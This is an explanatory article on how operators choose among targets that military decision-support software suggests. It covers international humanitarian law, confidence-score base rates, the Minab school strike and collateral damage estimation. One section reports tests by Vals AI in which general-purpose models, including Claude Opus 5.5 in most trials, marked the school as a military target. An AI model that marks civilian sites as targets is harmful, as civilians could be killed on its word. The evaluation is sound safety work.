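# Choosing the Least Harmful Target from a Machine-Suggested List

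## How a list of suggested targets reaches the person who chooses

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that gather and analyse information and make suggestions that a person accepts or rejects. Armed forces use them for supply, maintenance and war games, and also for deciding what to attack. For targeting, the program suggests objects or people as possible targets, and the operator, meaning whoever makes the choice, from a junior analyst to a general, picks among them. Well-known examples are the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender.

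Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

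Officials rely heavily on that difference. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote the American admiral Brad Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." That may well be true, but it doesn't settle how much the human still has to decide by then. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) raises the concern that, while software that sorts intelligence takes over some analytical work, software that nominates targets lets people hand over the judgement about who might live or die, even when a person formally still decides.

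In an invented case, an army wants to cut its enemy's supply route to a front. Its decision-support system suggests four targets, in order of military value: a rail station in a town, a road bridge in open country, a warehouse, and a minor crossing that carries a lesser road over the same river. The crossing has little traffic. The screen shows a high confidence score for the warehouse but not what is inside it. Nobody has yet confirmed that any of the four is a lawful target, and the operator has to decide which of them, if any, the army should strike.

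### How four candidates come to be on the screen

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) uses NATO's published doctrine to show that selecting a target is more like repeated filtering than a single act. Different people narrow a large pool of candidates by applying political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria, some of them several times. Software can now do part of the work at every stage, though no existing system does all of it.

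The list starts with data, such as drone video, satellite images, phone records and databases of known facilities. A program cannot suggest targets missing from its data, and errors in the data can lead it to suggest the wrong ones. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, trace the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to this stage. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed at least 157 people. Intelligence staff reportedly knew that the database entries were out of date, and a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency described records that had gone years without review, although internal rules required a fresh check every three to five years. On this account, a program could have suggested the school just by repeating an old error faster than anyone was checking. The account rests on press reports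 and one former insider's testimony in a documentary, since the Pentagon had issued no official statement when Woodcock and Dorsey wrote.

The next step is detection, in which the program labels what it finds as, for example, a truck, launcher or command post. Older systems follow rules that people wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning system compares an object with the thousands or millions of examples in its training data and reports how well the object matches. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that this "confidence score" measures the match with earlier patterns and is an imperfect guide to whether the label is true in the case at hand. Small differences in how sensors collect the data can make the score unreliable. Holland Michel cites a US Air Force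 targeting program that seemed to be right about 90% of the time but was actually right closer to 25% of the time. He also describes SKYNET, an American system that gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda than it gave many actual members, because reporters travel to the same places as the people they report on and use their phones in similar ways.

Readers of a ranked list can easily confuse a target's score for military value with its confidence score. Confidence concerns what the target is, while military value concerns how much its loss would hurt the enemy. No sensor measures that value, so somebody has to assign it a number, and Holland Michel lists a wrongly entered priority value among the ordinary ways in which such systems go wrong. If the rail station heads the invented list, it may be because an analyst gave rail freight more weight than road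 traffic months earlier, but the operator sees only that the station came first.

The system then drops any candidate that scores below a threshold, so the person choosing never sees it. Raising the threshold shortens the list and reduces false alarms but causes more omissions, which matter just as much to anyone trying to spare civilians. Holland Michel gives the example of a planning tool that people have set to favour speed above everything else, in a place where civilians are present and reducing the risk to them would have been the better aim. A person who picks the least harmful of four suggestions is choosing only among candidates that passed the threshold, and their scores may have taken no account of civilian harm.

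NATO doctrine is fairly clear about who sets the threshold for the political and legal filters, but it is harder to tell who sets the one inside the software. Engineers may fix it during development, when, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, people already settle general target types. Staff may adjust it when they calibrate the system for a particular theatre. Some future tools may change it automatically, according to the time of day or how close friendly troops are. In any of these cases, the operator may not know what the threshold is, or that there is one.

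Sari describes roughly the following checks outside the software. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing political body, decides which sets of targets may enter the process. The commander issues guidance on what the operation should achieve. Intelligence staff locate and describe each candidate, and those that meet the standard go on a Candidate Target List. Reviewers check whether the supporting intelligence is accurate and current. A formal validation then determines whether the candidate is a lawful target and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders specifying when and against what force may be used. The candidate then goes on a Joint Target List, a Restricted Target List or a No-Strike List. Staff rank the validated targets, and they assess the expected civilian harm before any target reaches the final list sent to the units. Before attacking,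 the crew or unit must still positively identify the object in front of them as the one on the list.

Commanders can also use these instruments to limit the software. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025) reports on an expert workshop about this idea. Participants considered rules of engagement still fundamental but in need of tailoring to AI. Such limits work only if someone loads them into the system. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after operators failed to load a no-strike list into the aircraft's guidance system, which helped lead the crew to mistake the hospital for a Taliban compound.

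All this describes deliberate targeting, which armed forces plan in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that are identified too late to be included in the plan and seem to need an immediate response. Staff apply the same criteria, but faster and less formally, and may know less about the target when they strike. A list of four names on a screen can therefore come after weeks of review or after almost none, and it may look the same either way. In the invented case, the list has come straight from the software, before the legal review.

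The display is the last filter. A system may show only the vehicles whose movements match a pattern, so the operator never sees the ordinary traffic that would put those movements in context. It may also combine detection, damage estimates and planning into one recommendation, where a person would once have reviewed each result before the next step began. Holland Michel warns that the human role can then shrink to approving or refusing a finished plan. Woodcock and Dorsey call this arrangement a "choice architecture". They argue that it moves operators from questioning intelligence towards approving it, because it removes the delays in which people used to notice that something was wrong.

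### Sharkey's five levels of control

People often describe the human role in terms of a loop. As DiNapoli (2026) summarises the usage in *The End of the Loop*, a human "in the loop" takes a direct part, one "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automatic process, and one "off the loop" is absent. These terms are too coarse for a list of targets, because someone who weighs four options and someone who clicks "approve" on one are both "in the loop".

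The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, offers a finer scale. Sharkey, who wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted it from research on how people supervise machines, and Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, sets out the academic case for it. The levels run from most human control to least:

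1. A person thinks the target through before starting any attack.
2. The program supplies a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. The program picks the target, and the attack waits for a person's approval.
4. The program picks the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal, and he rejects levels 3, 4 and 5 outright. At level 5 humans make no choice. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians. His example is the American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Against level 3 he cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which operators supervising missiles in flight became markedly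 less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

Sharkey accepts Level 2 grudgingly, saying it "could be acceptable" if someone shows that the operator really deliberates. The burden of proof thus seems to fall on whoever fields the system. Deliberating means assessing whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and whether any of the suggested alternatives is a permissible target. The operator must therefore be free to reject all four as unlawful. Sharkey adds that a person without enough time, or in a distracting setting, can overlook that a target is illegitimate. His general conditions for meaningful control also apply. The operator must fully understand the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice and respond to changes since the planning, take an active mental part in the decision, have time to consider both the target and the likely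 side effects, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

Sharkey singles out ranked lists as "particularly problematic", drawing on the psychology of fast and slow thinking. Fast, automatic thinking settles ambiguity at once, favours whatever someone has just suggested, and ignores missing evidence. He imagines a hurried observer who takes a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would show that the man is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Slower reasoning can correct such errors, but it needs time and attention, and stress leaves less of both. A hurried person given a ranked list will therefore tend to choose the first entry. Sharkey presents this as an inference from research on automated advice in general, and experiments on ranked lists can test whether people actually behave this way.

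Amoroso and Tamburrini use the same scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* but draw the lines differently from Sharkey. They make levels 1 and 2 the default and allow internationally agreed exceptions. They would permit level 3 against targets that people already chose at the planning stage, and level 4 for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets. They exclude only level 5 altogether. They are closer to Sharkey on level 2 than this suggests, though they accept it as a default, while he wants proof that the deliberation takes place.

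That proof is hard to supply from the design alone. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a Patriot battery has both a manual and an automatic mode, so its configuration and orders determine what kind of system it is at a given moment. Similarly, an operator who has ten seconds to choose from a list and always takes the top entry is working at level 3, regardless of how the system's documentation classifies it.

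### The law in outline

International humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs fighting in armed conflict, judges the choice by three rules.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both conditions can change, so a warehouse full of shells may stop being a military objective once the shells are gone and a relief agency has moved in. A program may correctly detect a weapon in someone's hands, but as Holland Michel notes, carrying a weapon does not by itself make a person a lawful target, even in an area of active fighting.

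Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected incidental harm (death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects) would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the rule concerns "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, the test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded beforehand from the information available, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Sari stresses that the target must be verified before any harm is weighed, because the rule presupposes a lawful target. No formula converts lives into units of military advantage, and the ICRC holds that a human must make this judgement and that software can at most inform it.

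Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the main precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise incidental harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Where several targets offer similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires them to choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf divides the use of decision support software into deciding what kinds of people or things are lawful targets, classifying individual cases, and identifying and locating them. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at all these stages. A check at the end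 cannot make up for a category drawn too widely at the start. The duty covers only what is feasible, and Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once a high tempo becomes normal, armed forces will regard slow checking as not feasible.

### The operator's task

People choosing from a machine's list can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, such as striking the rail station because it heads the list, or to miss a danger because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. An operator might, for example, dismiss an accurate warning that families are sheltering in the warehouse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies at the United States Military Academy and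 among the general public. Simply telling operators to trust the machine less is a poor remedy, because it may reduce automation bias while increasing algorithm aversion.

The choice has three steps. The first is to check whether the army may attack each suggested target at all. The operator needs to find out what is in the warehouse and whether the enemy's supplies pass over the minor crossing. The operator drops any target that fails this check, however high it ranks, and rejects the whole list if all four fail. The second step is to estimate the civilian harm that an attack on each remaining target would cause. The harm from attacking a station in a town may depend on the hour, and the harm from attacking a bridge may depend on who else needs it afterwards. The operator may then have to return to the first step, because attacking an otherwise lawful target is impermissible if the expected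 harm is excessive.

The third step is choice. The operator identifies which permissible targets offer a similar military advantage, then chooses the least-harm option, the one among them with the lowest expected civilian harm. The on-screen ranking first becomes relevant here because it can help the operator compare military value. Although it is the first thing the operator sees, it contains nothing about lawfulness or civilian harm. If destroying the bridge would hold up supplies about as long as destroying the station, the station's first place in the ranking is no reason to prefer it. If the crossing carries so little that the enemy would hardly notice its loss, its low risk to civilians does not make it an equivalent target.

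## Deciding whether each suggested target may be attacked at all

The operator has to decide separately whether each item on the list is a military objective. Under the two-part test in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. The contribution must arise from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. "Nature" covers things that armies build for fighting, such as tanks and barracks. "Location" covers places that matter because of where they are, such as a mountain pass. "Use" is what the enemy does with the object now, and "purpose" is what the enemy intends to do with it later. A vague hope that losing the object might one day hurt the enemy is not a definite advantage.

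None of the four suggestions in the invented case is military by nature, so the status of each depends on how the enemy uses it or intends to use it. Suppose this week's pictures show army freight wagons unloading at the rail station, army lorries on the road bridge day and night, and a few army lorries a day on the minor crossing. The station and the bridge are military objectives. Civilians also use both, but on the prevailing view shared use doesn't change that status, and the operator accounts for the civilian use when estimating harm. The crossing is less clear, but the lorries carry supplies and a small military advantage can still be definite, so the operator keeps it on the list. The warehouse is listed as an ammunition store, but the newest picture in its file is three years old, so the operator has no current evidence of the military use or intended use that would make it a military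 objective.

States disagree about whether some objects are military objectives. The United States includes those that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports that pay for weapons, while many other states and the ICRC want a closer link to the fighting. Two allies might therefore classify the station differently if it handled only ore for export.

Some lists include people, and a different test applies to them. An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attacker may not target a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

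The operator must also check whether a target has special protection beyond the ordinary protection of civilians. Hospitals, ambulances, medical staff and important cultural sites have it, as do dams and nuclear power stations, with narrow exceptions. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian work, and normally only after the attacker has given a warning that was ignored. Having a few enemy soldiers among its patients does not change its status. The Protocol gives schools no comparable protection, but it requires attackers to presume they are civilian when in doubt.

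### How much doubt is too much

That presumption is in Article 52(3), which also covers houses and places of worship. Article 50(1) contains a similar one for people. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption. If any doubt were enough, hardly any attack would be lawful, because intelligence is never certain.

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption for people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the attacker's information, could reasonably have believed that the person was a combatant. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law calls for a careful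 assessment of whether there are sufficient indications to justify an attack. The United States denied in its 2015 manual on the law of war that customary law contained such a presumption, but in the 2023 revision it tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The best argument for tolerating some doubt is that soldiers who wait for certainty while under fire may die. It is much weaker for a warehouse, where no one is under fire and waiting usually only delays the attack. It therefore seems reasonable to demand more certainty when waiting does little harm. Under all these formulas except the abandoned American one, the attacker needs positive grounds for thinking the target is military, and a three-year-old picture hardly provides them.

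### What "everything feasible" requires

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but Sari treats the duty as customary law, which binds the country anyway. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the target about to be attacked is the one these findings concern. An attacker can do three of these well and still hit civilians. Wolf recalls that attackers bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war after mistaking it for another building. In the warehouse case, the weak point is the reliability of the information.

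The drafters of the Protocol understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden. That burden may be delay, extra staff, more risk to the army's own troops, or the escape of real targets. On this reading, a headquarters can't refuse a check merely because it slows things down. But lives and delay have no common unit, and the army that bears the burden also does the weighing. Part of the burden also comes from the army's own timetable. A crew under fire may have only seconds, but staff planning an attack on a building that has stood in the same place for years can usually ask for a new picture, and a deadline they set themselves hardly seems to excuse them from doing so.

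The duty also extends to commanders. Wolf quotes a summary from the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets. If the operator cannot get a recent picture of the warehouse because nobody maintains the database, someone more senior may be at fault, but the operator still should not approve the target.

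### Why a confidence score is not a legal finding

The warehouse's high confidence score does not establish that it is a lawful target. Wolf distinguishes features that make a thing a lawful target from features that merely tend to accompany lawful targets. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and their uniform is only a sign of that, though usually a very good one. Ammunition inside the warehouse now would make it a lawful target. Satellite images don't show what is under the roof, so the program has to rely on signs such as a fence, a guard post and a wide loading yard. All of these may still be there long after the ammunition has gone, which would keep the score high.

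The score also doesn't cover the second part of the test, whether destroying the object would offer a definite advantage. Woodcock and Dorsey stress that machine-learning outputs are probabilities. Whether a given probability leaves too much doubt for an attack is a legal question that computing cannot settle.

Even the probability is easy to misread, because it depends on how common military objectives are. Suppose that a program examines 10,000 sites, of which 200 are military objectives. It correctly flags 180 of the 200 (90%) and wrongly flags 196 of the other 9,800 (2%). Only 180 of the 376 flagged sites, or 48%, are military objectives, so an operator who attacked everything on the list would hit more civilian sites than military ones.

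The same program classifies almost 98% of all sites correctly, a figure its makers could truthfully advertise. But a program that flagged no sites would classify exactly 98% correctly, because 9,800 of the 10,000 sites are civilian.

The share of flags that are correct is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of sites that are military objectives, *h* is the share of those that the program flags, and *f* is the share of civilian sites that it flags by mistake. The table keeps *h* at 90% and *f* at 2% and varies only *p*, which depends on the surroundings.

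| Military objectives among 10,000 sites | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | about 200 | 8% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

A program tested on a battlefield full of military vehicles may therefore do very badly in a city, even if it recognises each object just as well. Even at 98%, an army that attacked 1,000 sites would hit about 22 civilian ones, although the doubt about any single site might look small.

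The phrase "rate of false positives" can mean either the share of civilian sites that the program flags, which is 2% here, or the share of flags that are wrong, which is 52%. Wolf uses it in both senses, so anyone who hears such a rate in a briefing should ask which one it is.

### Precautions when software helps to verify

Wolf's first proposal is to measure how often the system flags civilians or civilian objects, and how many of these errors its operators catch. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the method distinguishes civilians from fighters well enough to be lawful. If the errors are extremely common and the operators do not correct them, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that the testing must take place under the conditions in which armed forces use the system, and warns that the American military has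 adopted large language models much faster than anyone can test them this way. The table above gives one reason to test under those conditions, since moving the same program to a different place can change how reliable its flags are.

The figures also help decide which further precautions an army must take. Wolf compares a system in which 20% of flags are wrong with one in which 1% are. Halving the errors would spare one civilian target in every ten flagged by the first system, but only one in every 200 flagged by the second. A slow and expensive improvement might therefore be obligatory for the first system but not for the second. An army may also have to consider going back to a slower method without the software if that method makes fewer mistakes. Wolf doesn't assume that it does, and in principle software need not do worse than people.

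The commander also has to choose a threshold for how closely a person must match a profile to be flagged as a target. In an example from Wolf, 99% of the people who match the profile completely are real targets, but half of the real targets don't match it completely. If the commander accepts partial matches, the system finds more real targets but also flags more civilians. Wolf wants the commander to quantify both effects before choosing.

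The operator helps by catching wrong flags. In the example of 10,000 sites, an operator who caught half of the 196 wrong flags and kept all the right ones would raise the share of right flags from 48% to 65%. Catching nine in ten would raise it to 90%. To reach 99%, the operator would have to catch about 194 of the 196.

Wolf sees two ways to catch the program's mistakes. The operator can use the program's own data to judge whether a suggestion seems plausible, which takes time, training and a system whose workings a person can follow. Or the operator can check information the program has not used. The second method seems more promising, because a person who studies the same outdated picture is likely to make the same mistake as the program.

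The new information must also help determine whether the target may be attacked. According to press reports, the only check on people Lavender suggested was whether they were male. Israel disputes these reports, and Wolf does not vouch for them. Such a check would catch wrongly flagged women but no wrongly flagged men.

Two more of Wolf's precautions address problems that an operator may never see. If most of the fighters in the training data belonged to one ethnic group, the program may treat that group's dress or appearance as a sign of being a fighter and flag civilians from the same group elsewhere. When one system identifies targets and another locates them, the second needs verification too, because a phone may have changed hands since the first system ran.

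### When the facts change

In the invented case, the operator sends the warehouse back for verification and should ask specifically for recent evidence of what the building holds and who goes in and out. Meanwhile, the operator carries on with the station, the bridge and the crossing. If the answer confirms that the ammunition is still there, the warehouse can return to the list. If no answer comes, it stays off, however high its score.

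Even after a target has been approved, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would breach the proportionality rule. The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but the duty to stop also applies to others, so a pilot who sees children in the yard of a supposed barracks must hold off even if a general approved the target. Suspending is the right course when a new fact raises a serious question that someone can still answer, such as why a passenger train is standing at the station.

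Sari argues that the duty to verify continues until someone has identified the actual object of the attack, so an approval can go out of date. If the enemy reroutes its lorries overnight, yesterday's finding about the bridge may no longer hold, even if the list still shows the bridge as approved. The duty to stop an attack helps only if someone who can act on the change learns of it.

### The school in Minab

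Woodcock and Dorsey traced the American strike on a school in Minab to old database entries. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated it from the base by 2016, according to satellite images described in NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school operated openly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds.

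The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the pictures showed "very precise targeting" of almost every building in the compound, including a clinic that had also been walled off from the base. Iran's foreign ministry called the strike deliberate, but Lewis thought an error was more likely, because the planners might not have updated their list of targets. In Sari's terms, the attackers hit the building they meant to hit but were wrong about what it was.

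At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

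The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the football pitch were already there, so the imagery's age alone would not explain the mistake. Somebody would still have needed to examine the images to identify the building, and then change its label.

The site went into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day. The officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to the Los Angeles Times said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it wasn't responsible for the data fed into the program or for detecting flaws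 in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Both accounts can be true, because a program can work as its maker intended while its users believe it is making a check that it wasn't set up to make. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

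Time was short as well. The American government had ordered an overwhelming assault, and its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of that team reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not required, and the officials could not say whether it would have revealed a problem. American doctrine has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is not known whether anyone used it for Minab.

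Most of this account of the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, and several outlets have repeated the same Bloomberg reporting, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The physical evidence is firmer. Anyone with access to commercial satellite images could have seen the wall and the playground, and looking at them would have taken little effort compared with almost any other precaution. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman quoted in Zee News' *Did AI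 and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* dismissed it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media first gave 165, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites an Iranian figure of at least 168. Later counts are lower. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from the nearby clinic, a total of 156. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Amnesty International reached the same total using Iranian data that nobody could verify independently.

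In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand questioned the early Iranian figures, asking why dozens of boys would have been in a girls' school. The list in ABC Color has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the school was probably wrongly described as a girls' school. Zand also said the pupils were children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and that Iran was using them as shields. Even if that were true, it would not make the school a military objective, and one side's breach does not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

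The Pentagon has published no findings from its formal investigation, which it opened under a general from outside Central Command after a preliminary review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* carried a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. By September, officials were saying that the main investigation had been all but complete for several months. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had linked the impact to an American attack before Congress in May, but ABC Color reported on 27 November that the United States had still not accepted responsibility. That week a court in Tehran held the first hearing in the families' civil case for compensation.

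### Testing general models on the same school

In November 2026, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested whether models would recognise the school as a school. For the company's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov gave general-purpose models real satellite images of the area and asked them to mark and prioritise military targets. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, years after the wall went up. Jaff and Ozerov counted the school as marked if a model drew a box over the building or placed a point inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

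EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals tested 14 models from eight developers, with 32 trials for each condition. On plain requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%). NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that this was double the rate of any other company's model. Three OpenAI models never marked the school.

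With 32 trials, these figures are rough. A true rate anywhere between about 50% and 80% could easily have produced the result for Opus 5.5, and a model that marked the school one time in thirty would have about a one-in-three chance of never marking it in 32 trials. The trials also cover only one place, so they cannot show how often the models would mark schools in general. A low rate does not prove that a model recognised the school, because a model that marks nothing would also have a low rate.

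The tests are not evidence of what caused the strike. Vals did not reproduce Maven, its data or the work of the people who used it. It also did not assess how accurate the models would be in American military use or whether their answers complied with the law. The reported error in February began with an old label in a database, whereas the models in the tests had recent pictures and no such label. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, saying that the tests assessed image recognition and not involvement in any real operation.

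Having a general model check old records against new pictures may not be a reliable remedy. Opus 5.5 had the new pictures and still marked the school in most trials. A check that uses a different kind of information may do better. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and pass any discrepancy to a person. For the warehouse, this could simply mean finding out whose name is on the door.

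## Estimating the civilian harm each option would cause

With the warehouse sent back for verification, the operator still needs to know how an attack on each target would affect civilians. Armed forces call this step collateral damage estimation, where "collateral damage" means incidental harm. Staff make the estimate before the attack, based on what they know about the location, time and weapon.

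The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is one of the most detailed public accounts of the method. The US military released this instruction under freedom-of-information law and has since replaced it with a classified version, so current practice may differ in places.

### How staff arrive at a figure

The instruction reduces the method to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects? Could the attacker spare them and still achieve the aim by changing the weapon or how it is used? If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause? Would that harm be excessive, or does a higher commander have to decide?

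Analysts work through up to five levels of review. At the first level, they draw a wide hazard area around the target. If it contains nothing of concern, they record the estimate as "low" and stop. If it contains something of concern, such as a block of flats, they record the estimate as "high" and go on to the next level, where they look more closely at the surroundings and shrink the hazard area by restricting which weapons the unit may use and how. Those restrictions can make the attack less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the crew, so the commander must balance the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to friendly forces. Analysts estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level. If that number exceeds a limit set for the operation, someone more senior makes the decision.

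"Low" therefore means that the risk is below a set threshold, and someone may still be hurt.

The casualty estimate starts from how many people are likely to be in each building by day and by night. Tables give typical population densities for different kinds of building. Where analysts can, they replace these with "pattern of life" information, which comes from watching who uses a place and when. The instruction includes sensible safeguards against undercounting. Analysts may not ignore a building because it is small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable. If they cannot find out who uses a tent, they assume it is as crowded as poor rural housing. If they estimate that nobody will be hurt in a cemetery, they should document the observations that support the estimate.

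For the rail station in the invented case, the analyst would want the timetable, a count of people on the platforms at different hours, and some idea of who lives across the road. The estimated harm could be very different for an attack at three in the morning and one at eight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable", and a figure is of little use without the time it applies to.

Dynamic targeting leaves less room for this analysis. An aircrew or a forward observer may make the estimate on the spot and pass it on by voice. The instruction calls this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

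The estimate informs the decision but does not determine it. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. Under the American instruction, staff likewise should not use the method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

### What the method leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and drivers passing the target. It also leaves out harm from secondary explosions, which happen when an attack sets off fuel or ammunition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge these gaps in their instruction and warn analysts and commanders not to treat the resulting values as "ground truth".

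Two of these gaps matter a good deal in the invented case. The civilians most at risk on a road bridge are the people driving over it, and an estimate that covers only nearby buildings would leave them out. At the warehouse, the stronger the evidence that it holds ammunition, the greater the danger of a second explosion, which the estimate also leaves out.

The estimate can also miss civilians whom someone has classed as fighters. Danielson et al. (2024) ran five studies to test one explanation for civilian deaths in military strikes, which is that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies and so worry less about harming them. An analyst who makes that assumption will produce a lower estimate of civilian harm for the same attack. The presumption of civilian status requires the analyst to start by assuming that such bystanders are civilians.

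An attack can also cause harm later and far from the target. If it cuts the power to a pumping station, for example, people may fall ill from dirty water weeks afterwards. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017) calls these "reverberating effects" and describes a growing consensus that attackers must consider them where they are reasonably foreseeable. It is less clear how far this duty extends. The British military manual gives the fairly easy example of burning fuel that flows from a military depot into a residential area. A manual on air and missile warfare excludes indirect effects that are too remote or that nobody could reasonably foresee.

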